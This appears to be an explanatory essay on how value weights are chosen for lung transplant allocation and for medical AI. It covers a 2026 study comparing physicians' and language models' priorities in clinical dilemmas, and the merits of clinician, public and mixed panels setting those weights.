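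The new system began with those weights in 2023, but in November 2025 the network's board held an emergency vote that raised the weight on efficiency from 10% to 15% and cut the other weights in proportion. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* says the aim was to reduce the number of lungs that bypassed the official ranking. In public comments on the change, patients wrote that the Lung Committee had unanimously opposed it and that the board had not consulted the public first. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and other patient groups wrote to the authorities to ask for an explanation.

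In earlier simulations, raising the weight on efficiency from 10% to 15% increased predicted deaths on the waiting list from 260 to 269. This is only a rough guide to the effect of the board's change, because the simulated version took the extra weight from different places and measured distance differently. The board may have had good reasons to accept some increase in deaths, since a ranking can't protect patients if hospitals bypass it. But it was changing a balance that specialists, patients and others had spent two years working out.

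### Comparing physicians' values with those of language models

Language models also make value judgments when they give medical advice, usually without published information on how much weight each value gets. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) estimated these weights from the models' choices. The team included Isaac Kohane, a physician and researcher at Harvard Medical School.

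The researchers wrote 50 dilemmas with a language model's help, and two physicians reviewed each one. In one case, a psychiatric patient could be held involuntarily or discharged. Both options were medically reasonable, but they favoured different values: respecting the patient's wishes (autonomy), doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. The researchers gave the dilemmas to 25 US physicians and put each one to 12 language models ten times. They then fitted the formula

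log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = Σᵥ *w*ᵥ*Δ*ᵥ

where *P* is the share of answers that chose the first option, *Δ*ᵥ is how much better that option serves value *v* than the alternative, and *w*ᵥ is the weight on that value. Someone who often accepts a medical risk in order to follow a patient's wishes will get a high weight for autonomy.

The physicians disagreed widely. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70% of their votes. Each model, however, tended to give the same answer when given the same case again, and the typical model did so at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. Models were no more likely to vary their answers when the physicians were divided.

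Eight of the models had priorities within the range of most individual physicians. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro) gave autonomy 6% to 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. Companies have since released newer models, which may have different priorities.

The ranking of values is less certain than the differences between models and physicians. When other physicians relabelled which values each option served, the top value stayed the same for only six of the 12 models, but the models that differed most from the physicians were largely the same. The physicians were volunteers, mainly from academic hospitals, so another panel might also have had different priorities.

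No patients took part, so the study can't show whether the physicians' weight on autonomy is what patients want. Agreement with physicians is also a poor target where physicians are divided. If 60% of the profession favours one option, a single embedded clinician chosen at random has a 40% chance of favouring the other. With three clinicians chosen at random, there is still a 35% chance that most of them will favour it. Patients who dislike one doctor's priorities can seek a second opinion, but a model built around those priorities would give similar advice to everyone.

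Research of this kind is still new. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compares how language models and people choose between kidney patients, describes itself as among the first studies to test models' alignment with people in medical dilemmas. Direct comparisons of doctors with patients are also hard to find, so the lung exercise is useful despite its small and uneven sample.

### Who should set the weights

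Some people would leave the weights to clinicians, as trustees for their patients. Clinicians have a professional duty to act in patients' interests, and they see what happens when a decision goes wrong. They can also speak for patients who are too ill to take part. Under this arrangement, a panel of physicians would write an AI system's goals, much as physicians already write medical rubrics. This works well when nearly all patients want the same thing, such as an ambulance for a suspected heart attack.

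Relying on clinicians' judgment works badly when patients compete for care, because a duty to one's own patient doesn't determine which patient should come first. Clinicians' choices may also differ from what patients would choose for themselves. Chandak and colleagues cite research that found doctors' beliefs about appropriate treatment predicted regional differences in US health spending better than patients' preferences did.

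Others argue that the weights should come from patients and the public, who live with the consequences and pay for the care. When the benefit and harm of a decision fall on the same person, developers could do this by leaving the threshold adjustable. The model would estimate the risk, the doctor would explain what treatment involves, and the patient would decide how much risk to accept. The model would still need a default threshold for emergencies and for patients who don't want to choose.

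An adjustable threshold won't work for scarce organs, because every patient could reasonably choose the weights that put them first. The weights have to come from a wider group, which may leave out some of the people affected. In the 2020 exercise, people who had received lungs could take part, but those who had died waiting for them could not. Participants may also misunderstand what a factor measures. And a majority may give too little priority to an unpopular minority, such as people whose liver disease was caused by drinking, so public preferences need legal and ethical limits.

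Mixed panels try to combine medical knowledge with the views of the people affected. For an AI system, clinicians would estimate the results of each option, developers would simulate them for every patient group, and the whole panel would choose the weights. The lung exercise came fairly close to this, and its participants' views changed the policy.

But a panel's result can depend on who is on it. Suppose every doctor would give urgency 75% of the weight and every patient would give it 50%. A panel of eight doctors and two patients would average 70%, while one of two doctors and eight patients would average 55%. Choosing the panel is therefore a value judgment too, and whoever chooses it should publicly explain why. Patients may also defer to specialists on questions that sound medical but aren't, which is a reason to collect everyone's weights privately before any discussion.

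If managers can later change the weights without consulting the panel, as critics say the lung network's board did, they may abandon the panel's agreement when it becomes inconvenient. To guard against this, developers could publish the weights with the model and require a new simulation and a public explanation for any change. Emergency changes could expire unless the panel approves them.
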